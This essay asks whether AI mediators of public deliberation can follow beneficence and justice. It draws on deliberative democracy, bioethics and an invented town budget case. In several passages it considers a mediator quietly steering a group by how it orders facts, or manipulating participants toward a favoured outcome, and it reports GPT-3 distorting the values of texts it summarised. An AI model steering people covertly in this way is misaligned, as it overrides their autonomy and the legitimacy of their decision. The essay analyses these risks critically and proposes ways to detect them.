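# Can AI mediators of public deliberation be designed to follow beneficence and justice?

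## Public deliberation, AI mediators and the two principles

An AI mediator is an AI system that assists communication between participants in a public discussion. It may summarise what they have said, guide the discussion, or draft a statement for all of them to accept. Newer mediators run on language models, which learn to interpret and produce language from large amounts of text. One way to judge a mediator is by two principles of professional ethics, beneficence and justice. Beneficence means acting for the good of others. Justice means giving people what they are due, including a fair share of benefits and burdens and a fair say. Both principles come from medicine and medical research, where they guide human professionals, and it is not obvious that they apply to software that handles political arguments.

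### What deliberation adds to a vote

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons about a shared question before anyone decides it. Suppose a town must decide whether to move money from a bus route to home care, and five residents meet to discuss it: a pensioner who takes the bus to the clinic, a student who takes it to college, a woman who looks after her father at home, a care worker, and a shopkeeper who uses neither service but helps pay for both. They could simply vote, and a three-to-two majority would settle the matter.

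Deliberative democrats think something would then be missing. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* (Gutmann and Thompson, 2004) defines deliberative democracy as a form of government in which free and equal citizens, and their representatives, must justify their decisions to one another. They must give reasons that everyone concerned can understand and that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could accept. Their discussion must end in a decision that is binding for a time but open to later challenge. On this view, the shopkeeper would have to justify the claim that whoever pays the most tax should choose.

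The exchange is supposed to produce legitimacy. A decision or procedure is legitimate when those bound by it have good reason to accept it, even if they disagree with the result. Gutmann and Thompson tie this to scarcity. The town cannot afford both services, so somebody loses, and the loser has better reason to accept the decision if the others weighed her claim on its merits than if they merely had more bargaining power. Lafont, another theorist of deliberation, emphasizes coercion. Residents have to live with the new timetable whether they like it or not, so they owe one another reasons for it. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, whom Peter quotes in *Deliberative democracy*, extends the idea to whole institutions. He says citizens see institutions as legitimate to the degree that they make free public deliberation possible.

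In all three versions, legitimacy comes from citizens giving reasons to each other. On this theory, a machine-written text that everyone liked would lack that source of legitimacy if it were produced without the exchange. Gutmann and Thompson expect disputes to continue after discussion, partly because some moral values conflict no matter how generous people are. This idea is close to what philosophers call value pluralism.

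*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews studies in which participants learned facts, revised their views and, when they thought the process fair, accepted unwelcome outcomes more readily. It is a position paper, though, and much of this evidence comes from forums with careful sampling and trained human facilitators, so it may not apply to AI-mediated discussion in a chat window.

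### Citizens' assemblies and Fishkin's trilemma

The best-known such forum is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, describes a lottery with two stages. A public authority first invites a very large number of people picked at random. A second draw among those who volunteer then fills the seats, so the assembly includes only people who chose to respond.

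The OECD's list of prominent cases includes Ireland's assemblies of 2016 to 2018, which considered abortion, climate change and other subjects, and led to referendums or new laws. It also includes the French climate convention of 2019 and 2020, which influenced the country's Climate Act. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* (2025), public authorities in 28 countries ran 716 assemblies and similar processes between 1979 and 2023. Of the 148 that took place from 2021 onwards, 70% were local or regional, so a typical one is more likely to consider a bus route than a constitutional amendment.

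These processes are limited by how few people take part. The 716 counted involved a little over 80,000 people across more than four decades, or roughly 110 per process. Enríquez and colleagues give the usual size of an assembly as 50 to 200 people.

The political scientist James Fishkin has described the underlying difficulty as a trilemma. The three goals are political equality (every voice counts the same), mass participation and real deliberation, and institutions that secure two of them tend to lose the third. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, review the familiar institutions, each of which the town could try. In a referendum on the bus route, every resident has one equal vote, but few will study the transport budget when their vote is one among thousands. An open online forum lets anyone argue at length, but organised groups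 and people with free time will do most of the arguing. An assembly of fifty residents can deliberate thoughtfully and as equals, but the rest of the town doesn't take part.

This claim covers only the institutions that people have run so far. The three goals may still be compatible, so technology might make a difference. Time is also part of the problem. Tessler and colleagues cite the reform of kidney allocation in the United States, where patients, experts and advocates took 20 years to work out a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

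The case for AI rests largely on cost. Enríquez and colleagues argue that software can prompt people to reflect, sort thousands of comments and keep a discussion civil, so each extra participant adds computing time instead of staff time. That would clearly widen participation. It is less clear that it would spread deliberation, because a resident who types one comment and never reads anybody else's has not deliberated, however well software processes the comment. Reber (2026), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that much of what engineers offer amounts to "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools". Enríquez and colleagues partly agree. They want AI to make information easier to reach, but they warn against speeding up the slow work of understanding other people and changing one's mind.

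### What an AI mediator can do

Four jobs cover most of what people now ask of these systems.

- Summarising: the mediator condenses many contributions into a short account. If four hundred residents write to the town about the bus, it might set out the main reasons on each side and how many people gave each one.
- Facilitating: the mediator joins a live discussion and helps to run it. When the shopkeeper and the care worker have been arguing for ten minutes, it might invite the student to speak.
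- Drafting group statements: a group statement is a short text meant to express what the participants can jointly accept. For the five residents it might propose keeping the morning buses and moving the money for the evening ones to home care. The Habermas Machine, an experimental system from Google DeepMind, does this job.
- Coaching: the mediator works with one participant at a time. The pensioner might ask for help in turning her anger about missed appointments into a point that the others can answer.

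Reber divides the field slightly differently, into moderation, translation, facilitation, summarisation and writing assistance. Reber's example of a possible use is a platform where citizens help write local transport policy. Reber considers the potential still largely unrealised.

A survey of existing platforms fits that judgement. Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere, in *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, started from a list of 27 online deliberation platforms and had assumed that all of them used AI. Of the twelve that answered, six did. The most common use was automated reports, on four platforms, and none reported using AI to check facts. The sample is small and platforms change their tools quickly, so the survey shows cautious early practice rather than what the technology can do. The better-known examples are also fairly modest. On vTaiwan, which began in 2015, software called Pol.is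 maps public opinion so that participants can see where they agree or disagree with others. The platform Assembl has a chatbot that helps citizens write their comments.

Some of these jobs are much easier to check than others. Reber observes that researchers know fairly well how to evaluate a translation between two languages but know far less about how to evaluate a synthesis of a political debate that reflects all the opinions in it. There is no single correct summary of the bus discussion to check a draft against. One summary could open with the pensioner's missed appointments and another with the cost of each near-empty evening bus. Every sentence in both could be true, and they might still lead the group towards different decisions. This influence on what a group decides, intended or not, is called steering. A mediator that drafts or summarises cannot avoid it altogether, since it has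 to put something first and leave something out. Its designers therefore need a standard for making those choices well, and beneficence and justice are candidates.

### Where the two principles come from

Beneficence and justice come from the ethics of research on human beings. In the Tuskegee study, which began before the Second World War, American researchers observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men, and kept withholding effective treatment long after it became generally available. In 1974, after this and other abuses, Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to identify the principles that research should follow. The commission's *Belmont Report*, published in 1979, named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

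Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. The commissioners treated beneficence as an obligation, though in ordinary speech it might mean kindness, and gave it two rules, which were to do no harm and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Justice concerned who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. They noted that in the nineteenth century poor patients on hospital wards had served as research subjects while private patients got most of the improved care. They listed five accepted formulas for a just distribution (equal shares, need, effort, contribution to society and merit) but did not choose among them. The choice matters a good deal for the bus route, because a rule of need favours whoever depends most on a service, who might be the woman's father or the pensioner,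 while a rule of equal shares may favour neither.

The commissioners agreed on less than the list's later fame suggests. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the text, recalled the work in a 2004 interview, *Tom Beauchamp*, held in the US health department's (HHS) oral history of the Commission. When he joined the staff, the commissioners had chosen three words but had not agreed on what they meant, and the staff director told him "it's your job to find out". No principle formally outranked another, but Beauchamp thought that in practice respect for persons was a precondition, because research could not go ahead without adequate consent, and that justice got the least attention of the three.

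In the same years, Beauchamp and James Childress were writing the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which sets out four principles for medicine: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not doing harm), beneficence and justice. Each principle is binding unless a weightier moral consideration overrides it in a particular case, and nobody can rank the four in advance. Users have to specify what a principle requires in a given situation and balance it against the others. In a retrospective forty years later, the two recalled that they had started from rival theories. Beauchamp leaned towards judging acts by their consequences and Childress towards rules of duty, yet both could work from the same list. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes that an AI mediator could serve people who disagree deeply, but the method they shared still leaves the weighing of principles to someone's judgement.

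Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) extended the four medical principles to AI in *AI4People*. They collected 47 principles from six documents on the ethics of AI and found that the four medical principles covered most of them. They added a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?). If a group statement omitted the student's point, explicability would entitle her to learn why and to know whom to complain to.

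Beneficence and justice are therefore only two principles from a longer list. The Belmont version of beneficence already includes the rule against harm, so together they cover three of the four medical principles. They do not cover the fourth, autonomy, so designers must also consider whether residents consent to having an AI system handle their words at all.

### A doctor, a patient and five residents

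The principles originally addressed professionals with a duty of care towards a particular patient or research subject. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that their effectiveness depended largely on this setting. Medicine has a common aim, the patient's health, and fiduciary duties, meaning legal or professional duties to put the client's interests first. It also has centuries of professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and bodies that can punish those who break the rules. Mittelstadt found that AI development had none of this to a comparable degree, and that a private company's main duties run to its shareholders. He allows that public institutions may carry an implicit commitment to the public interest, which would help more if the town ran the mediator itself than if it rented one. Since then, the European Union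 has adopted its AI Act of 2024, which Reber counts among the necessary guarantees for democratic uses of AI, but not as a sufficient one.

Floridi and colleagues met a version of this problem when they asked whether "we" are the patient or the doctor in this analogy, and answered that it depends on who "we" are. The analogy fits a mediator even less well. A doctor can usually help the patient in the room without taking anything from someone else there. Among the five residents, what helps the woman's father may strand the pensioner, and most bus riders are not at the meeting. The residents have also met to work out what would be good for the town, so a mediator that arrived with its own answer would pre-empt them.

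Designing a mediator to follow beneficence and justice therefore raises three questions. The first is whether designers can build in the principles so that they change what the system writes about the bus route in ways others can check. The second is what happens to that attempt when the five disagree, carefully and in good faith, about what is good and what is fair. The third is who decides which reading of the principles the mediator follows: the company that built it, the council that pays for it, or the residents whose words it handles.

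## Turning beneficence and justice into requirements for a mediator

If a town's contract said only that "the mediator shall act beneficently and justly", the town could not tell whether the supplier had complied. The builder needs to know whose good counts and what the system must do about it, and critics need to know what would count as failure.

Reber, who works with a project that evaluates language models for use on civic platforms, describes one way to turn a principle into a test. The researchers break a broad principle such as participation into indicators, one of which is equal consideration, and then ask a separate question about each job an AI system might do. They ask whether a summariser gives more space to certain ideas or groups of citizens, and whether a facilitator steps in more often on particular ideas. Counting the lines a summary gives to the student's point is easier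 than agreeing on what equal consideration means, but people still have to decide how many lines would be right.

The same steps can turn beneficence and justice into requirements for a mediator, but each word covers several demands, and we can only tell them apart in a case with some detail.

### The facts of the bus and care case

The five residents and the figures that follow are invented. The bus route costs the town £240,000 a year. Of that, £80,000 pays for buses after six in the evening, which about a dozen people use on a typical night. The town also sends care workers for an hour a day to each of sixty people who cannot manage alone at home. Another forty, including the woman's father, are on a waiting list.

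An hour of care a day costs £8,000 per person per year, so the evening bus money would pay for ten of the forty, and the money for the whole route would pay for thirty. The council has asked the five for a recommendation and will make the decision itself. None of the hundred people who receive care or are waiting for it is at the meeting, mostly because they cannot easily leave home.

### Whose good a mediator should serve

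On the narrowest reading, beneficence covers only the five people in the room. A mediator does them good if it treats them with respect, doesn't manipulate them, and leaves them with a better understanding of the question and of one another. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes how language models can simplify official language for migrants, elderly people and people with cognitive disabilities. A mediator that did this could let the pensioner read the transport budget herself instead of relying on the shopkeeper's account.

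Participants' approval is a poor measure of this kind of good. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) criticises the Habermas Machine because its validation relies on how participants ranked the statements. On this view, the success of deliberation depends on how it affects people's understanding, which user satisfaction doesn't prove. The criticism is partly fair. The developers also measured whether groups became less divided, but people can converge on a statement without understanding why anyone opposed it. A better check would be to ask the shopkeeper to explain the care worker's position, and then ask the care worker whether the explanation was right.

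A broader reading includes everyone the decision affects. Human mediators have argued about this for decades. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, examined disputes in the United States and argued that mediators should take responsibility for outcomes as well as the process. They should worry about an agreement's effects on groups with little or no representation, its long-term effects, and joint gains the parties have missed. His concern for poorly represented groups applies to the hundred people at home.

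An AI mediator could point out that some stakeholders are absent, or it could try to speak for them. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, built a tool that transcribes a conversation as it happens and generates comments that absent stakeholders might make, and used it in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants and facilitators reported that the tool started new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered. They also found some of its comments too general and worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The new discussions were a benefit, but they are not evidence that the absent stakeholders would have recognised their own views in the comments.

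*The Deliberative Deficit* goes further, arguing that simulated deliberation differs in kind from real deliberation because language models lack the variety of perspectives that gives deliberation its value. This seems right about simulated consent, since nobody has accepted anything when a generated care recipient "accepts" shorter visits. But it seems too strong about simulated questions. "Has anyone asked the people on the waiting list?" is a useful question whatever produced it, and the council could answer it with a few telephone calls. The matter is harder for people who cannot be consulted, such as future generations. In *Building Consensus*, after more than twenty years of mediated disputes, Susskind still listed whether fairness requires proxies for them as an open question.

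On the most demanding reading, a beneficent mediator should move the group towards the best policy. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* recounts a case from Oregon in the early 1990s that gives reason for caution. A state commission, trying in good faith to do the most good with a limited budget, ranked several hundred conditions and treatments for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It ranked them mainly by comparing costs and benefits, and capping a tooth came out much higher than removing an appendix. After a public outcry, no state official could keep defending the list, and the commission turned to community meetings to revise it. An AI mediator that calculated the best use of the evening bus money would face a similar problem, because it would need a figure for how many missed college classes equal one hot meal.

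### The paternalism objection

Even if the calculation were right and the evening money would do more good as home care, a mediator that worked towards that result would be taking the decision away from the citizens. This is the paternalism objection. Gutmann and Thompson make the underlying point about officials, who cannot rightly settle an issue just by claiming to know what is right for their fellow citizens. They have to seek the views of the people who will live with the result.

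Stulberg (2012), who first answered Susskind in 1981, argues that a mediator without neutrality looks like a bully or a philosopher king, and that citizens should criticise the courts and agencies that promote such mediation. Software makes this worry more serious. A human mediator who favours home care has to say something in the room, where the shopkeeper can object, whereas a language model can have much the same effect by putting a particular fact first in the group statement, and it can do this in every town that uses it.

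Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, so the objection is strongest when the five would be harmed by their own mistake. If the mistake would instead harm people at home, stopping the five would protect third parties, which most people accept in other settings. One could still object that the mediator lacks authority, because nobody elected it or asked it to protect anyone.

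A common reply is that beneficence should apply only to the quality of the process. The mediator gets the facts right, lets everyone speak and reports their views faithfully, while the residents decide the outcome. Stulberg's position is similar, since he thinks neutral mediation itself serves justice and protects people's dignity and freedom. Developers also have a practical reason to like this approach, because outsiders can check a summary for accuracy without first agreeing about the bus.

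But suppose the discussion goes well and the five agree on a compromise. They will keep every bus and share the existing sixty hours of daily care among all hundred people, so that each visit lasts thirty-six minutes instead of an hour. The pensioner and the student keep their route, the woman's father comes off the waiting list, and the shopkeeper pays no more. The care worker voices doubts but goes along. Only the sixty people who already receive care are worse off, and some of them need the full hour to wash, dress and eat. If the mediator is responsible only for the process, it has no grounds to do more than write up the compromise clearly.

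Oregon's list had a similar flaw. Only people below certain incomes qualified for the scheme, so rationing it set some poor residents against others, and the people it would affect most were absent from the process. Participants who saw the unfairness had to go beyond the agreed agenda to call for a larger budget, and legislators eventually found some of the money. Deliberation helped to expose the injustice, which counts in favour of the process reading, but it could do so only because people were free to challenge the question they were given. A mediator that kept the five to "bus or home care" would have prevented such a challenge.

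Democratic theorists have had the same argument about democracy as a whole. Pure proceduralists think theory should specify fair procedures and leave the content of laws to citizens. Their critics reply that fair procedures can produce unjust laws, and that procedures such as majority rule themselves rest on moral ideas, including the equality of persons. Gutmann and Thompson treat both procedural and substantive principles as provisional, so that citizens can challenge either in later deliberation.

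A mediator can take a workable middle position by treating questions about the outcome as part of a good process. Before the group settles on any draft, the mediator asks who the draft would burden and whether those people have had a say. It asks the same questions about every option, including those its designers favor. If nobody has consulted the sixty, the mediator notes this in the group statement but does not rewrite the compromise.

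This approach still has a drawback. If the five hear the questions and disregard them, the thirty-six-minute visit goes to the council with the group's endorsement. That is tolerable as long as the council reviews the recommendation and can later reverse its own decision. It would be much harder to defend if the group's decision were final or the harm permanent.

### Speaking time, minority views and the worst off

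Justice divides in a similar way. The easiest version to check is an equal chance to speak, since a facilitator can log who has spoken and invite the student to speak. Reber considers equal consideration more important than equal speaking time, because people need different amounts of time. The shopkeeper can explain a tax bill in a minute, while the woman may need five to explain what a night with her father involves. Unequal speaking time is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it may be harmless.

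After everyone has spoken, the mediator has to decide how much of each view to include in the text. Justice here might mean giving minority views fair weight, which could mean either space in proportion to support or enough space to stop an unpopular view from vanishing. In a group of five, strict proportion gives a lone dissenter a fifth of the paragraph, which may be only one subordinate clause. Tessler and colleagues lean towards proportion across the set of draft statements that a system generates, though they would let single drafts favour one view or another. They add that designers could deliberately amplify minority voices through the aggregation rule, which turns individual rankings into one collective choice. Reber likewise thinks a moderator who must be neutral towards contributions might still be responsible for making sure a minority position is heard. A builder cannot aim at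 "fair weight" until someone has chosen between these meanings.

Another reading of justice gives priority to the worst off. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory Westerstrand (2024) adapts into guidelines for AI in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*. Rawls proposed that everyone should have the same basic liberties. He accepted social and economic inequalities only if they come with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He meant these principles for a society's main institutions, which are far larger in scale than the wording of one group statement. Westerstrand applies them to any organisation that provides or deploys AI systems, partly because such systems affect people's lives so deeply.

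Even then, someone has to identify the worst off, who may not all be among the forty people on the waiting list. A pensioner who lives alone and misses her treatment may be worse off than a man on the list whose daughter looks after him.

### Credibility and the norm of calm argument

A person can have plenty of time to speak and still not be believed. In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the title term for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her opening example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, in which a man dismisses a young woman's correct suspicion of murder with the words "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". An accent can have a subtler effect, seldom making anyone reject an obvious truth but lowering the speaker's credibility just enough to tip a listener into disbelief.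 The listener then misses a piece of knowledge, and the speaker is wronged specifically as someone who knows things. Fricker calls this whole class of wrongs epistemic injustice.

"Equal credibility" is a slightly misleading label for the requirement that follows. Fricker denies that credibility is scarce, like money, and has to be shared out fairly. Speakers should get as much credibility as the evidence that they are telling the truth supports. The care worker, for example, deserves more credibility than the shopkeeper on how long it takes to wash and feed a frail person. The requirement is to treat the same claim with the same evidence equally, whoever makes it.

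It is doubtful that software can commit this injustice in Fricker's sense, because she locates the ethical fault in prejudice and excludes innocent and even careless error. *Equity Bias* (2026) nevertheless applies the idea to models that have learned from the data of dominant groups and systematically diminish marginalised voices, and *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies it to systems that rank down or mistranslate contributions in less dominant languages. A builder can leave the question of blame open. If the mediator drops the care worker's point because of how she writes, the harm to her is the same whether or not anyone was prejudiced, and the same test would detect it.

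Tessler and colleagues identify one such danger in the preference predictor, the part of the Habermas Machine that estimates how much each participant would approve of each draft. Language models may make worse predictions for people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in other languages. If the predictor is wrong about the care worker, the system counts a preference she does not hold.

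Fricker's other form of epistemic injustice, hermeneutical injustice, concerns gaps in the concepts that people share. *Equity Bias* warns that a model trained on culturally dominant data may lack the means to interpret experiences outside it. Suppose the town's papers sort everyone into service users, staff and taxpayers, and the mediator organises its summary under the same headings. Every line of the summary could be accurate and still leave out a daughter who gets up four times a night to care for a parent, because she fits none of the headings.

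The rules of discussion can also favour some speakers. In 1997 the political scientist Lynn Sanders used jury studies to argue against extending deliberation too eagerly. Women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less than well-off white men and almost never became foreman, and other jurors interrupted or dismissed them more often. Juries are a fairly favourable setting for deliberation, so Sanders expected deliberation to reproduce social inequality elsewhere too.

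According to Scudder (2015), Sanders and the political theorist Iris Marion Young both argue that allowing only rational argument favours people who already have power and excludes groups that rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric. Young would also allow greeting, rhetoric and storytelling, which she thinks help people communicate when they share little understanding (Evergreen State College, *Elements of communicative democracy*). A story can show what life is like in a particular social position and where a person's values come from. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also opposes the idea that citizens must set aside their particular loyalties and look only for what they have in common. If the woman had to speak only as a resident, and not as her father's daughter, she would have to leave out most of what she knows about home care.

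An AI mediator could impose the norm of calm argument without anyone noticing, because making angry prose measured is one of the most common uses of language models. Coaching the pensioner to sound like a council officer has the same problem, because it helps her tonight but confirms the standard that put her at a disadvantage. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* calls for models that can adapt to different registers (the styles of language people use in different settings), so that a consensus does not reflect only elite viewpoints. Anonymous written contributions might also help, since they remove interruptions and accents, though not differences in vocabulary and fluency.

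Stories also have weaknesses. A vivid account of one missed appointment can outweigh forty people on a list who haven't spoken, and the other residents need a claim they can assess. The mediator should therefore keep each story with the claim it supports, and should not give either less weight because of its tone. Testers can check this by submitting the same point as a calm argument, an angry complaint and a story in dialect, then comparing how much of each the summary keeps.

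### One discussion, two drafts

Suppose the pensioner, the student and the shopkeeper want to keep the full timetable. The shopkeeper's reason is that care costs tend to grow. The woman and the care worker want to move the evening money. They all ask the mediator for a group statement of one short paragraph.

If the mediator weighs views in proportion to their support, it opens the paragraph with the majority's wish to keep every bus, then reports that two of the five would rather fund care for ten more people. If it gives priority to the worst off, it opens with the forty people waiting for help, explains what £80,000 would do for ten of them, and mentions the timetable last. Both drafts are accurate and include each side, but a councillor in a hurry would take a different recommendation from each. Since only one point can come first, no wording can fully satisfy both readings.

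Rawls put basic liberties ahead of benefits to the least advantaged. Westerstrand infers that AI systems should not manipulate people, or nudge them in ways that reduce their autonomy, even for the sake of the worst off. A mediator that quietly rearranged the facts to win over the shopkeeper would therefore breach the more important principle to serve the less important one. It could instead report the balance of opinion as it is and add a separate paragraph, under its own heading, on how each option affects the people who have least. This works for a page of text but less well for a one-sentence statement, where the town would have to choose a reading and tell the residents which one it chose.

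### Principles written for democracy

Beneficence and justice came to this subject from medicine, so it makes sense to compare them with principles that theorists wrote for democracy. Gutmann and Thompson's best-known three are reciprocity, publicity and accountability. Reciprocity and publicity are part of their definition of deliberative democracy, which holds that people owe one another acceptable reasons and must give them openly and intelligibly. Accountability means that decision-makers must answer to the people their decisions bind. Gutmann (2001), in *An Interview with Amy Gutmann*, also includes liberty and opportunity, which come from theories of justice, so the two sets of principles overlap. She adds that people can use these principles to evaluate the deliberative process and may also reinterpret them through it. The five residents could therefore challenge the mediator's rules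 as well as its drafts.

Reber proposes five principles for AI on civic platforms: participation, political and ethical pluralism, responsibilities, deliberation, and agreements and disagreements. Reber started from a list of seven principles by V-Dem, an academic project that compares democracies, but found that it neglected pluralism and responsibility. The five principles have nineteen indicators in total. Some concern the discussion itself, such as whether participants justify their claims and whether anyone changes position. Others concern the outcome, such as whether participants accept an agreement or a disagreement as legitimate.

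Compared with these lists, beneficence and justice lack a major element, the exchange of reasons. Suppose each of the five people types an opinion at home and the mediator returns a statement that is clear, careful about the absent and fair to every view. The mediator could pass nearly every test described so far even if nobody had answered the care worker's doubts about a thirty-six-minute visit. The Habermas Machine experiments came close to this arrangement, because participants criticised the drafts but did not talk to one another directly.

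Beneficence and justice also don't account for the value of disagreement. Reber treats disagreement as sometimes valuable in its own right and wants systems to provide for it, but a designer who thinks only about benefit and fair shares may see a split group as a problem for the mediator to fix. The two principles, by themselves, don't require the council to publish the mediator's instructions or name someone to answer complaints either.

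The democratic lists have a different weakness. Reber's indicators deal mostly with the people who take part, while beneficence is mainly concerned with the hundred people at home. The indicator that comes closest to covering them is whether participants have considered the consequences of their proposals. A builder would do best to take requirements from both sources, as in the table below. The table treats the "good policy" reading as a limit on the mediator because of the paternalism objection.

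| Reading | Requirement | Observable sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence: good for the participants | Give accurate information in plain language and use no hidden persuasion | Afterwards, residents cannot correctly explain the options or one another's reasons |
| Beneficence: good for everyone affected | For every option, identify who bears the cost and whether they have had a say | The statement recommends shorter visits and omits that nobody consulted the sixty recipients |
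| Beneficence: good policy | Set out the known effects of each option without promoting one | Testers swap the majority and minority opinions, and the drafts still lean towards the same option |
| Justice: equal chance to speak | Offer each participant a real opening to contribute | The facilitator repeatedly passes over someone who has tried to speak |
| Justice: fair weight for minority views | Follow a published rule, either proportion or protection | The draft omits a view that two of the five hold |
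| Justice: priority to the worst off | Report effects on the people who have least, under a visible heading | The draft gives the savings but leaves out the waiting list |
| Justice: equal credibility | Treat the same claim and evidence alike in any dialect, tone or form | A point survives as calm argument but disappears as an angry story |
| Reciprocity | Carry reasons between participants and invite replies | The final draft appears before anyone has answered the care worker's objection |
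| Publicity | Publish the mediator's instructions in terms residents can understand | Residents cannot find out why the mediator dropped a point |
| Accountability | Name a person or body that answers for the mediator's conduct | The council and the supplier each refer a complaint to the other |

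## Handling disagreement about the principles themselves

Several requirements in that table leave a choice open, such as whether minority views get proportional space or a guaranteed minimum. The designer must choose, because the mediator has to do one or the other every time it writes a group statement. The five residents may disagree about that choice as much as they disagree about the bus. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "prioritization challenge". An AI agent that takes part in a mediation has to put someone's values first, perhaps the parties' or the paying client's, and any decision will conflict with the values of at least one person involved.

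The philosophers Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls each gave a reason to doubt that better evidence or longer discussion would remove the disagreement. Berlin's reason concerns values themselves, and Rawls's concerns the people who hold them.

### Berlin on values and Rawls on people

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin rejected the old belief that all good things are ultimately compatible. He thought that there are many basic values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, which can conflict, and that no common measure can rank them all. This view, called value pluralism, implies that even the right choice can involve a real loss. If the town moves the evening money, ten people get care, but the student loses her way home from evening classes, and their gain does not restore what she lost.

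*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes value pluralism from relativism, which denies that shared standards are possible, and from monism, which holds that there is one ultimate moral truth. Pluralists accept that conflicting values can each be legitimate, but they can still judge that one deserves priority in particular circumstances. A pluralist could therefore say it is wrong to cut sixty people's visits without asking them.

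Designers face this problem when the software has to compare drafts by a single score, because any such score weighs bus trips against hours of care. Language models can contain such weights even when nobody chose them. If Berlin is right, no amount of data will reveal the correct weights, so someone has to choose which ones the mediator uses.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that people who live under free institutions will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life, even if they reason carefully and in good faith. He attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex, moral concepts are vague at the edges, and people weigh the same considerations differently because they have led different lives. The care worker, who has washed people who can no longer stand, may weigh them differently from the student, who has waited an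 hour in the rain for a bus. Even if Berlin were wrong and a single correct ranking existed, people could still reasonably disagree about what it was.

The designer's problem is legitimacy, because even a mediator that followed the correct ranking of the principles would be imposing it on residents who had good reason to doubt it.

One of the two problems can exist without the other. If all five residents supported the thirty-six-minute visits, they would have no disagreement to resolve, but the sixty people at home would still lose something that the gain to the forty doesn't replace. A mediator can respond to Berlin by stating what would be lost under each option, without combining the gains and losses into one total. That would not satisfy Rawls, who wanted rules that people with different outlooks can all accept.

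### If there are moral truths, should the AI apply them?

Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. Moral realists think that some are true whatever anyone believes. This suggests that if such truths exist, a sufficiently capable AI could find and apply them, and nobody would need to negotiate over principles.

The usual answer is that being right does not by itself entitle anyone to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know which treatment is best and still have no right to force it on a competent patient. Similarly, the care worker may know best how to spend £80,000, but the others are still entitled to a say.

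Realists have a good reply. The claim that being right doesn't entitle anyone to rule is itself a moral claim. If it is true, an AI that knew the moral truths would know it too and would leave the decision to the residents. If it is false, the objection fails. Some realists could go further and cite Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have. We defer to pharmacists about doses for roughly this reason.

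The reply shows that realism and democracy are compatible, but it doesn't help the town much. The council has to decide whether to trust the mediator before anyone knows whether it is right, and residents cannot easily tell an AI that has found a moral truth from one that is confidently wrong. Raz also made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and a town's budget is a plausible example. On Berlin's view, one of the truths might be that several rankings are acceptable, which would leave the AI with no single answer to apply.

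An AI with a good moral argument could still offer it openly for the five to accept or reject. But the designer would also need principles for everything else the mediator does. There are four main ways to choose them when people disagree.

### Thin procedural principles

One approach is to give the mediator rules about its own conduct but none about the result. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) includes such instructions. The AI helper must not argue for or against the policy under discussion, praise or criticise a participant's stance, imply that one position is more reasonable than another, or try to make a participant less extreme. A mediator with these instructions could ask the shopkeeper what someone on the waiting list might say in reply, but it could not hint that the reply should change the shopkeeper's mind.

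Keeping the mediator out of the argument works best when everyone affected is present and the options are clear. Residents who disagree about a bus service may readily agree that the mediator should not join the argument, and anyone with a transcript can check whether it did.

But the rules don't settle many of the decisions that steer a group. For example, "Do not advocate" doesn't determine whether the mediator should open the group statement with the buses or with the waiting list.

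### Principles on which different outlooks overlap

Rawls's answer to reasonable disagreement was an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religious and philosophical outlooks support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He contrasted this with a truce, which people keep only while neither side is strong enough to break it.

A designer who followed Rawls would collect candidate principles and keep only those that each outlook can support for its own reasons. Suppose the pensioner believes in a religious duty to the sick, the student believes in equal rights, and the shopkeeper believes in keeping promises. All three could agree that nobody should lose a service without a hearing. This principle would have ruled out the thirty-six-minute compromise, which thin procedural rules would allow.

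Some evidence suggests that language models also preserve the values in a text better when its wording has been widely negotiated. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. The summaries often changed the values in the originals. GPT-3 presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and turned a humanitarian appeal by the German chancellor Angela Merkel into a case for immigration control. It better preserved the values in texts from the United Nations and its cultural agency UNESCO, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the language. The study was exploratory and GPT-3 is now an old model, so the results offer only a hint about how to word a mediator's principles.

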